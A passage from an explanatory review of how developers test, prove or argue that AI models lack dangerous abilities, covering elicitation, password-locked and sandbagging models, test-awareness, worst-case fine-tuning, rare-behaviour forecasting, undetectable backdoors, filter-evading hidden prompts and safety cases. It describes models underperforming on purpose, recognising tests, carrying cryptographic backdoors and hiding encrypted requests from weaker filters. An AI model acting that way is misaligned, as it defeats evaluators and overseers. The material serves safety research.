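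Strong evidence from elsewhere, such as the developer's record, could make a tester more confident. But if each new model has the same unknown chance of being safe, n safe models out of n raise the expected chance for the next one only to (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models in a row, the eleventh would still have a 1 in 12 chance of being unsafe, even if it closely resembled the others. New AI models often differ from their predecessors in exactly the abilities that worry testers.

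*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### Skills hidden behind a password

A score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model can fail a task it is able to do. The statistics so far don't account for this, and repeating a poor method would not fix it, however many times it was done. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance, and the elicitation gap is the difference between that performance and the measured one.

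Nobody can measure this gap directly in an ordinary model, because nobody knows the model's best performance. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this by deliberately hiding a skill. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skill without the password, so they could compare the result with the known best performance.

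They also had to define when a model has a skill. They count a skill as present if some reasonable prompt brings it out, but not if the prompt supplies the skill itself. Asking a model to act as a professional translator would be a reasonable way to test its French, but giving it a French–English dictionary in the prompt would not. This definition suits a model that people can only prompt. It leaves out abilities that a user could add with tools or fine-tuning, which a developer of open-weight models also has to consider.

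Fine-tuning on a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill in programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject usually recovered hidden skill in others, even when each had its own password. When a small model had been locked from the start of its training, recovery took two to four times as many examples, which was still a small number.

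However, the examples had to be good. Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above that model's level but often left them well below their own best. More examples of the same quality did not close the gap. This would be a serious problem for anyone testing a skill in which the model surpasses every available expert, because nobody could write good enough examples.

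Testers who can recognise a good answer but can't produce one can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successes. This recovered much of the hidden programming skill. It worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very small one, because the model almost never solved a problem, so the training had almost nothing to reward.

### The auditing games

A password lock is a simple stand-in for sandbagging, which is performing below one's ability on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined whether testers could find sandbagging models. A red team from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones had hidden skills. Two did. The other three were harmless, though the red team had given two of them odd habits to attract suspicion.

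One of the locked models, Cedar, performed like a much smaller model on nearly everything. The other, Oak, performed below its ability only in hacking challenges. Its password was the spacing in its tool description, so it underperformed with the usual format.

The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly and recommended Cedar as the only model fit to use. It was also highly suspicious of Yew, a copy of the small model the team had been given as a harmless reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a larger model to be more capable, so it interpreted Yew's ordinary mistakes as deliberate.

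With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the blue team identified Cedar and cleared one harmless model, for a total of two out of five. During the game, the blue team tried every method in the table except adding noise to the weights, which the teams tried only afterwards, when they knew the answers. Some results for the other methods, such as training Oak on a hacking solution, also come from this later analysis.

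| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Reading the answers | nothing suspicious in Cedar, frequent false alarms about harmless models |
| Trying other prompts | helped some harmless models more than Cedar |
| Classifiers for deception in internal activity | flagged Cedar, but double negatives caused false alarms |
| Training on one correct solution from the same test | recovered all the hidden skills, but also improved some harmless models |
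| Training on a different test | helped Cedar on most tests, but not Oak on hacking |
| Training the model not to refuse | recovered nothing |
| Adding noise to the weights | small and unreliable gains |

Training against refusals failed, which is surprising because earlier studies, including one by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), had recovered locked skills that way. Taylor and colleagues point out that such studies often used training data much closer to the tests.

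Training on one solution removed sandbagging well, though it was a poor way to tell which models were sandbagging. A developer who wants to show that an ability is absent mainly needs to remove sandbagging. If a model still fails after good fine-tuning, there is less reason to worry that it was holding back. If it succeeds, the ability counts whether or not the model was hiding it, because an opponent could do the same fine-tuning. The method can overestimate an ability, but that is a safe error for an upper bound. For example, it raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, although the password raised it by only 13.

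These results may be too optimistic about real sandbagging. A password-locked model follows a fixed habit, whereas a model that reasoned about its situation might resist the training. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines models that avoid trying good answers during reinforcement learning, so that the training has nothing to reinforce. Monitors could detect the simple forms of this behavior created for the study. Real sandbagging might also be easier to catch if the model has to write out its reasoning before deciding to underperform. Taylor and colleagues studied only ten models, with one blue team, so their results do not give a reliable detection rate.

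Newer methods give testers more options but don't settle whether an ability is absent. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that sandbagging changed the connections between some attention heads. Disabling the most-changed heads recovered more of the hidden ability and left honest performance nearly intact.

Another method comes from psychologists who test people for faked memory loss. Someone who knows nothing should still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. On 100 questions, a guesser would score 10 or lower less than once in 7,000 tests, so a score that low suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models that had been told to underperform. The models tended to favour answers in a particular position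 instead of avoiding the correct ones, so this check could miss them.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can distinguish a test from real use could behave differently in each, even when the questions are the same. The 3/n bound would then apply only to its behaviour in tests, however many attempts the testers made.

Models can already tell tests from real use fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They measured performance by AUROC, here the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best. The best of the 12 was Claude Opus 4.6, so today's leading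 models may well do better.

This ability is hard to measure because the results depend on the choice of examples and the wording of the questions. Every model rated sessions written by Claude models as more like real use than sessions written by GPT or Gemini models, so a poor mix of examples could change the ranking. Wording that worked well for one model could be nearly useless for another. The study corrected for both problems, but it measured only what models can do when asked directly. It did not examine whether they consider, without being asked, that they might be in a test, or whether they act on it.

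A model's internal activity can also differ between tests and real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activity of six models, and all of them separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But information can be present in a network without affecting its answers.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which changing a model's internal sense of being tested also changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. It also cites a study in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The results may differ because a model's written remarks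 don't always reflect what drives its answers.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Declining seems reasonable for a test of how a model tends to behave. For a test of ability, testers can do better by fine-tuning the model to do the task and seeing how far it gets.

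### Fine-tuning towards the worst case

A developer can leave a safety margin by attacking its own model before release with more skill and money than it expects most opponents to have. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with gpt-oss-120b before the company published the model's weights. They assumed an opponent who had technical expertise, good data and at least $1 million of computing time, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

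They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods to make one version as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. For comparison, they used o3, a stronger closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

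The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It did very well on written questions and beat the human experts' score on one set, but it was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal tests and lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

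Training for hacking made little difference. The gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, where an attack takes many connected steps, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field.

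This is much stronger evidence than a test of the released version, which scored zero on one set of biology questions only because it refused to answer. It still gives only a lower bound on what an opponent could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple. They also did not try further pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

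Those omissions may matter more for hacking than for biology. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction. This suggests that the reduction achieved little, and that an opponent might gain little by restoring the data. In hacking, most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon. Better scaffolds address these weaknesses, so they could raise the score even where more training on hacking did not.

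An opponent could also try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. That many attempts would probably attract attention on a live system, but would be much less of an obstacle to someone searching published code for flaws in private.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A company that keeps its weights private faces a different problem, the number of prompts its model receives. Popular models answer billions of queries a day, while a test set typically has hundreds or thousands. If one query in a million produced dangerous information, a 1,000-query test would almost certainly miss it, but a service answering a billion queries a day would produce it about 1,000 times daily.

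Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests by using more than a count of successes. A prompt that fails once may still have a small chance of working on another try, because models choose their words partly at random. They estimate that chance for every prompt in the test and look at how the highest chance grows as the number of prompts increases. If p_max(n) is the typical highest chance among n prompts, they find that roughly

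−ln p_max(n) = A × n^(−k)

where A and k are constants that they estimate from the ten most successful prompts in the test.

For example, suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in a million tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000. Then −ln p_max, where p_max is the best prompt's success rate, has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the best of 100,000 will work 1.7 per cent of the time, and the best of a million 6.5 per cent. A test that ran each of the first 1,000 prompts once would most likely have found nothing.

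Jones and colleagues tested requests for information about dangerous substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest chance that any one of 90,000 prompts would elicit the information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. In this wider range, 34 per cent of forecasts were too low, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates matter most for safety because they could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

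The method is useful as an early warning, but a company could not safely use it alone to certify that an ability is absent. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful answer, which is quicker to calculate than the chance of any useful answer. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would require extrapolating by a factor of a million.

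The forecast also requires the test prompts to come from the same source as the real ones. An opponent who learns from each failure and adapts the next prompt breaks that assumption. A password-locked skill also breaks it, because the failures of ordinary prompts don't show what an unusual one would unlock. Fine-tuning is a better test of what a determined opponent could elicit, while forecasting is better for estimating what many users might find by chance.

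### What a negative result supports

What a developer can conclude from a failed test depends on who will have access to the model.

| Who has access | Suitable test | Claim that a negative result supports | When to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| people who can only send prompts | many realistic prompts, forecasts for larger numbers, and fine-tuning to reveal hidden skills | the ability will rarely appear in similar use | when the model, its tools or its users change |
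| customers who can fine-tune the model through the company | the strongest fine-tuning that the company's limits allow | customers are unlikely to restore the ability within those limits | when the company relaxes the limits or better training data appear |
| anyone with the weights | worst-case fine-tuning with good examples, tools and a stated budget | an opponent with similar means is unlikely to reach the dangerous level | when better methods, tools or partner models appear |

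Even a claim about a stated budget depends on which methods the testers thought to try. A careful developer would therefore want the fine-tuned model to fall well short of the dangerous level, leaving a safety buffer like the one Davidson and colleagues suggest.

A company that runs its own model can respond to a bad test result by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. The developer of an open-weight model can repeat the test but can't recall the copies. No one can calculate how long a test result for an open-weight model will stay valid, because methods for using the same weights keep improving.

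Comparisons with other models change differently over time. OpenAI also found that, on most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. If still better open-weight models appear, gpt-oss will add even less to what an opponent can do, even as the total danger grows. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level this way, without any single release making a large difference.

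## What mathematical proof can show

A proof can cover every input, including those no tester would think to try. A proof that a model lacks an ability would be much stronger evidence than any number of failed attempts to elicit it. Several theorems that seem to rule out such proofs each cover less than people often suppose.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given property of its results, unless every program has that property or none does.

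The standard proof, which appears in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), starts by supposing that such an algorithm exists. Say it recognises dangerous programs, and let q be one of them. Take any other program M and any input w, and write a new program M′ that treats its own input y as follows:

1. It runs M on w.
2. If that run ever finishes, it computes q(y).

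If M finishes on w, M′ behaves exactly like q and is dangerous. If M runs forever, M′ never produces any output. Checking M′ for danger would therefore reveal whether M finishes on w, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it does not rule out a proof about a particular program, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes. The theorem also applies only to what programs compute, not to how they run. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on a certain input, which anyone can settle by running it for seven steps.

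Unlike the arbitrary programs covered by Rice's theorem, a neural network performs a limited number of operations on an input of limited length and then stops, so in principle someone could check every input. In practice there are too many inputs to check, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts of 20 tokens. An agent with unlimited time and memory is closer to an arbitrary program, but a scaffold can limit both.

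### Behaviour that no efficient test finds

Cryptography creates a more practical obstacle. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits.

One of their constructions uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. The company treats part of each input as a message m and the rest as a possible signature σ, and turns the honest classifier h into

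h′(m, σ) = the company's chosen answer if σ is a valid signature of m, and h(m, σ) otherwise

Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which h and h′ differ, even with access to the weights. Someone who has the weights might still notice that the network contains a signature checker.

Goldwasser and colleagues studied classifiers, but a signature could also unlock a hidden skill, like a password that nobody can guess. Fine-tuning might not reveal the skill either. The researchers prove that anyone can rewrite a network, making it only slightly larger, so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged. A tester would notice that training had no effect but would still not have found the skill.

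Their other main construction also hides the backdoor from people who inspect the weights. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, which classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The honest training method draws the numbers gᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer chooses the gᵢ so that adding a secret vector to x shifts every term by about half a period. Since cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz), every term changes sign and so does the answer. Telling these gᵢ apart from honest random numbers would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are intractable. The trainer needs to tamper only with the random numbers and can use the correct data and algorithm.

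*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this to deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The trainer can then use the secret to make very different inputs produce almost the same output. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, even a test with unlimited computing power can distinguish tampered weights from untampered ones only slightly better than chance, by a margin of roughly √(m/n).

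Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer knows some of the pairs, which is why inspecting the weights helps so little.

Nobody has proved an equally strong result for ordinary language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but only if honest developers also scramble their networks with a cryptographic tool that is still far from practical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) works towards a result for ordinary pretrained classifiers with several layers.

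All these results concern a trainer who deliberately hides something, and they do not suggest that this would happen by accident in honest training. A regulator who receives finished weights from an untrusted developer cannot reliably rule out a backdoor by inspecting them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training itself, including the source of the random numbers. Adding noise to each input also helps if the noise is larger than the changes that activate the backdoor.

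### Filters weaker than the model

A developer might leave a dangerous ability in place and screen out requests for it with a smaller model that uses less compute. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no such filter can work.

Their main argument uses a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can solve but only after a certain amount of computation. The puzzle is to find

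r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes p and q, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without the primes, the solver has to square r repeatedly, t times in a row, and extra computers don't help. Whoever set the puzzle can first reduce the exponent to e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1) and then calculate r^e. With p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow route takes ten squarings. The shortcut gives e = 1,024 mod 20 = 4, and so the answer 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a much larger t.

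An attacker can encrypt a harmful request with the answer to a puzzle, which makes the request look like random bits. Language models use random numbers to choose their words, so the attacker can use these bits in place of those numbers to generate a prompt that reads like an innocent one. The target model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle to decrypt the request, and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

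The theorem shows that such a model exists, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their example may be contrived. An ordinary model would not decode hidden puzzles unless someone had trained it to or it had learned to collude with attackers. The result also doesn't apply to filters as powerful as the model or to monitors that read its internal activity. But if the model and the attacker share a secret key, the result extends to every polynomial-time filter, including filters stronger than the model.

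Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check a model's answers. This result is less worrying for misuse, because solving the puzzle hidden in the answer takes exponentially longer than running the model, so a person who wanted the hidden content could not extract it either unless they knew the primes. The proof assumes that the answer affects the world as if someone had solved the puzzle.

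They also argue that a Scientist AI weaker than an agent could not guard it reliably, while one as strong would make the agent unnecessary. The second claim is less convincing, since a predictor can be as intelligent as an agent without having the agent's tools or permissions. Ordinary code can still restrict those permissions despite these theorems, because it doesn't need to recognise a harmful request. The theorems also don't apply to a model that lacks the harmful ability, since a hidden request would achieve nothing.

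### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. They compare this to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Their proposal has three parts:

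- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof or other certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

If S is the system, W the world model and φ the specification, a typical guarantee has the form

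Probability(S violates φ, according to W) ≤ ε

The strongest version is a proof that the system S never violates the safety specification φ. Weaker versions bound the probability of a violation, or estimate a bound that becomes accurate with enough computation. The case for Scientist AI is one of these weaker versions. Every version is only as reliable as the world model W and the specification φ. Dalrymple and colleagues want W to cover all relevant future effects and to err on the side of caution. They acknowledge that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to define formally.

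The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach. The original 2024 plan included training AI systems to do the modelling and proving, but ARIA (2025) stopped that part because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. A revised plan from May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million set aside for that training to mathematical tools that many AI agents can use at once. It also moves away from seeking an early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann, the programme's director, considers such an agreement less likely than before.

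The programme now starts with cybersecurity, where the systems to verify are made of code. Ammann cites an American military project in which verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, among them a manned helicopter. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes £22 million for eight new projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware, and some of these projects aim to contain AI agents. This work could make permission limits much more reliable, but it would not show what a model inside those limits is capable of.

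### Proofs about small networks

Proving something about the model itself requires reasoning about its weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with about 8,300 weights each. The networks were trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by trying them all.

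They then looked for shorter proofs based on how the networks work. A network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next lower number, and copies the numbers it attends to into its answer. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore focus on inputs with at most three different numbers and use them to bound the accuracy on all the others. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

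| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9 |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2 |
| The same without one technique for limiting errors | 2 million | 34.9 |

Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation they rely on never fits the network's weights perfectly. Each part of the network contains noise that the explanation doesn't account for, and a proof has to cover the case where all the noise combines in the worst possible way. If 100 parts each add an error of 1 in a random direction, the total is typically about 10, but the proof has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to proofs about larger models.

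Later work extended the method to harder tasks, but not to much larger networks. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied one-layer transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. In the network they studied in most detail, a layer of 512 neurons approximates an integral, much as rectangles can approximate the area under a curve. This let them bound the layer's error without trying every input. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) provides similar proofs for networks that combine rearrangements of four or five objects. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, guarantee that a part extracted from a network agrees with the whole across a continuous range of inputs.

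The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, sets a stricter standard, requiring an explanation to account for nearly everything that training put into the network. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) reports that the largest network its researchers more or less fully understand by this standard has 32 weights. Despite considerable effort, they do not fully understand a network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that works on much wider networks with random weights. Handling trained networks remains an open problem and would probably require access to the training history.

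These proofs mostly put a lower bound on a network's performance. Proving that an ability is absent requires an upper bound. The method of Gross and colleagues could in principle provide one, because it works with any numerical score. But the proof would have to assume that the unexplained noise helps the model as much as possible, and in a model with billions of weights that assumption would probably make the bound too loose to be useful.

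In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark suggests replacing the network with code that has been proved correct. In his example, a program extracts the method a network has learned for adding numbers, rewrites it in Python, and proves that the result adds all numbers correctly. This approach suits skills that fit into a short program, which may not be true of virology or conversation.

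### Dickson's objections and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had formally verified that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they had not proved that the rover would land safely. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

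Dickson doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats well enough. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need detailed data about the starting conditions. A proof may also describe a different machine from the one in use. Someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the proof they received is about the system that answers.

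Critics replied that Dickson had chosen an unnecessarily hard version of the problem, since proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answered the objection from Turing's halting problem by arguing that engineers can design their systems for verification, so they don't have to verify arbitrary software. He also argued that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday events. Knowing the laws is of limited help, because, as another commenter who agreed with him about them noted, calculating even an oxygen nucleus from them is probably far beyond today's supercomputers.

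The replies are convincing about specific machines with specific forbidden outputs, but they don't help with a claim that a system is harmless in general. One commenter asked how a developer could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server through a series of normal requests. The specification would have to include every way the rest of the world can break. This is even harder in biology. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares what such proofs would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

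The practical objection that formal proofs take experts too long has weakened considerably. Engineers used to attempt them only when the stakes were very high. In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and AI has since solved several long-standing open problems in mathematics. A small, separate program can check every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. But Dickson had already conceded that AI would help with proving, and his doubts were about modelling and specification. Ammann likewise expects that, as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

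### Stating "narrow" and "passive" formally

The networks that pick the largest of four numbers seem as narrow as a system can be. A natural specification would be that the network does no better than chance at any task except finding the largest number, however people encode the task as numbers and decode the answer.

This specification fails because a scaffold that called the network often enough could use it to play chess. If 10 stands for "false" and 60 for "true", the largest of four such numbers is 60 when at least one statement is true, so the network computes "or". A scaffold that swaps "true" and "false" in the answer computes "none of these", and engineers can build any digital circuit from that operation alone.

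The scaffold would be doing all the significant work. A better specification would limit how much the network improves on the best the scaffold could do without it. The network would then pass, because any scaffold can find the largest of four numbers by itself. But the proof would have to cover every scaffold within some limit of size and running time. There are about 10^2408 programs of 1,000 bytes, too many to check one by one. For a language model, the proof would also need a list of all the tasks that matter and a way to score each of them.

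"Passive" is easier to state for a system with an approval step:

at every time t, if the system acts, then a person has approved that action

Engineers could prove this claim about ordinary code, but three of its terms limit what the proof would show. One approved "action" may be running a file that does ten thousand further things. The code can verify that an approval arrived through the right channel, but not that a "person" read the request and sent the approval. "The system" means the system with its approval step in place, whereas Aguirre requires it to stay passive under modest modification. Deleting the step is a modest modification, so the proof would have to cover the model in every scaffold an opponent has the resources to write, which is the same difficulty as before.

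Claims about a system's format avoid this difficulty. The number-picking network always returns one of 64 answers, so each call yields at most 6 bits of information, however people encode the question. A hundred calls yield at most 600 bits, about as much as 75 characters of ordinary computer text. This bound follows from the design, whatever the network has learned, so it would still hold after fine-tuning. It does not limit how much harm an answer can do, since one bit is enough to order a missile launch.

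## Safety cases and certificates for a missing property

A test or a proof alone does not show that a system is safe to release. If a model has failed 300 hacking exercises, its developer still has to explain why it would also fail to help someone attack a power company. A safety case sets out that explanation so an outside body can check it and issue a certificate.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that states the conditions under which the case holds. The developer writes the case, a reviewer looks for gaps, and the company's board or a regulator makes the decision. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, so the developer has the burden of proof.

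In their sample case, the developer has to show that the system has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Nobody could confirm that by observation alone, since the 3/n bound would require 30 million years of operation without such an event. The sample case also includes a safety margin for a year of expected improvements in prompts and scaffolds, and for further training with about a tenth of the pretraining computation. Once progress uses up this margin, the developer has to write a new case.

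### The inability argument step by step

The simplest safety case for an AI system is an inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried and had no safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for cyberattacks. Its main steps are as follows:

1. The developer states the harm. Here the claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks once deployed. Goemans and colleagues do not put a number on "unacceptable", because nobody can yet measure such risks reliably.
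2. The developer lists the routes to the harm. Each route combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who finds and exploits flaws in critical national infrastructure.
3. The developer chooses stand-in tasks for each route. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a practice system. One set tests finding flaws, and another tests exploiting them.
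4. The developer sets a threshold and tests the system against it. The system must not raise the non-expert's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice.
5. The developer argues that the results reflect the system's real ability. This means showing that the testers tried hard enough to elicit it and that the model was not sandbagging.

Suppose non-experts with a search engine solve 5 of 40 exercises and apprentices solve 15. If non-experts who also have the model solve 7, that supports the claim, and if they solve 15, that refutes it. The developer would also have to test the model as an agent, since someone with programming skills could get more from it that way than by chatting with it.

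Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", ways a step could fail. For example, a company that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly. A state may have a private collection of software flaws and could fine-tune the model on better examples than the testers had. The template deals with such gaps partly by setting cautious thresholds.

Some assumptions have no evidence behind them, such as the developer's assumption that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons a model might score below its ability. The template also recommends testing the easiest routes, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. That inference is reasonable for people, but AI systems can have very uneven abilities, like the letter-series programs that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested.

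New kinds of attack are a bigger gap, because nobody can design exercises for an attack that nobody has thought of. For these, the template relies on monitoring and on plans for revising the safety case and taking the system offline. These measures may be sensible, but they are not evidence of inability, and a developer can't take an open-weight model offline.

Doubts also accumulate from step to step. If a developer is 95 per cent confident in each of five independent steps, the confidence that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest adding probabilities in later work.

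The template dates from 2024, when developers mostly argued that their models were safe because they weren't capable enough to cause harm. Developers can no longer make that argument in cybersecurity for many strong models, including open-weight ones such as GLM 5.3.

### The safety engineers' criticism

AI developers tend to build a model first and then argue that it is safe because their tests found nothing wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) considers this a departure from what other industries mean by a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers in such industries start writing them when development begins and update them until the system is retired. The paper argues that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes don't crash. Testing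 how an engine copes with a bird strike is only one step among many.

They also criticise the cyber template because its claim about new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

Their alternative begins with a list of hazards, which are possible sources of harm. The developer eliminates each hazard if possible, and otherwise makes the harm less likely or less severe and records the remaining risk. A named risk owner accepts this risk or pays to reduce it further. British safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop only when the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A hazard log keeps track of all this after release.

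For a missing ability, this approach would give more weight to how the developer made the model. Leaving virology out of the training data would count as an attempt to eliminate a hazard, and the tests would check whether it had worked. A reviewer who knows what was in the training data has a reason to expect the model to fail even on virology questions that the tests didn't include.

Feakins and colleagues' example is less convincing. They consider it impossible to remove all knowledge relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data because there is too much of it. They therefore rely on training the model to refuse dangerous requests, with further safeguards for the remaining risk. But the filter in *Deep Ignorance* largely kept knowledge of biological threats out of a model with little downside, whereas refusal training leaves such knowledge in place. Their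 example could support a safety case for a hosted model, but not a claim that an open-weight model lacks the knowledge.

### Autonomy certificates

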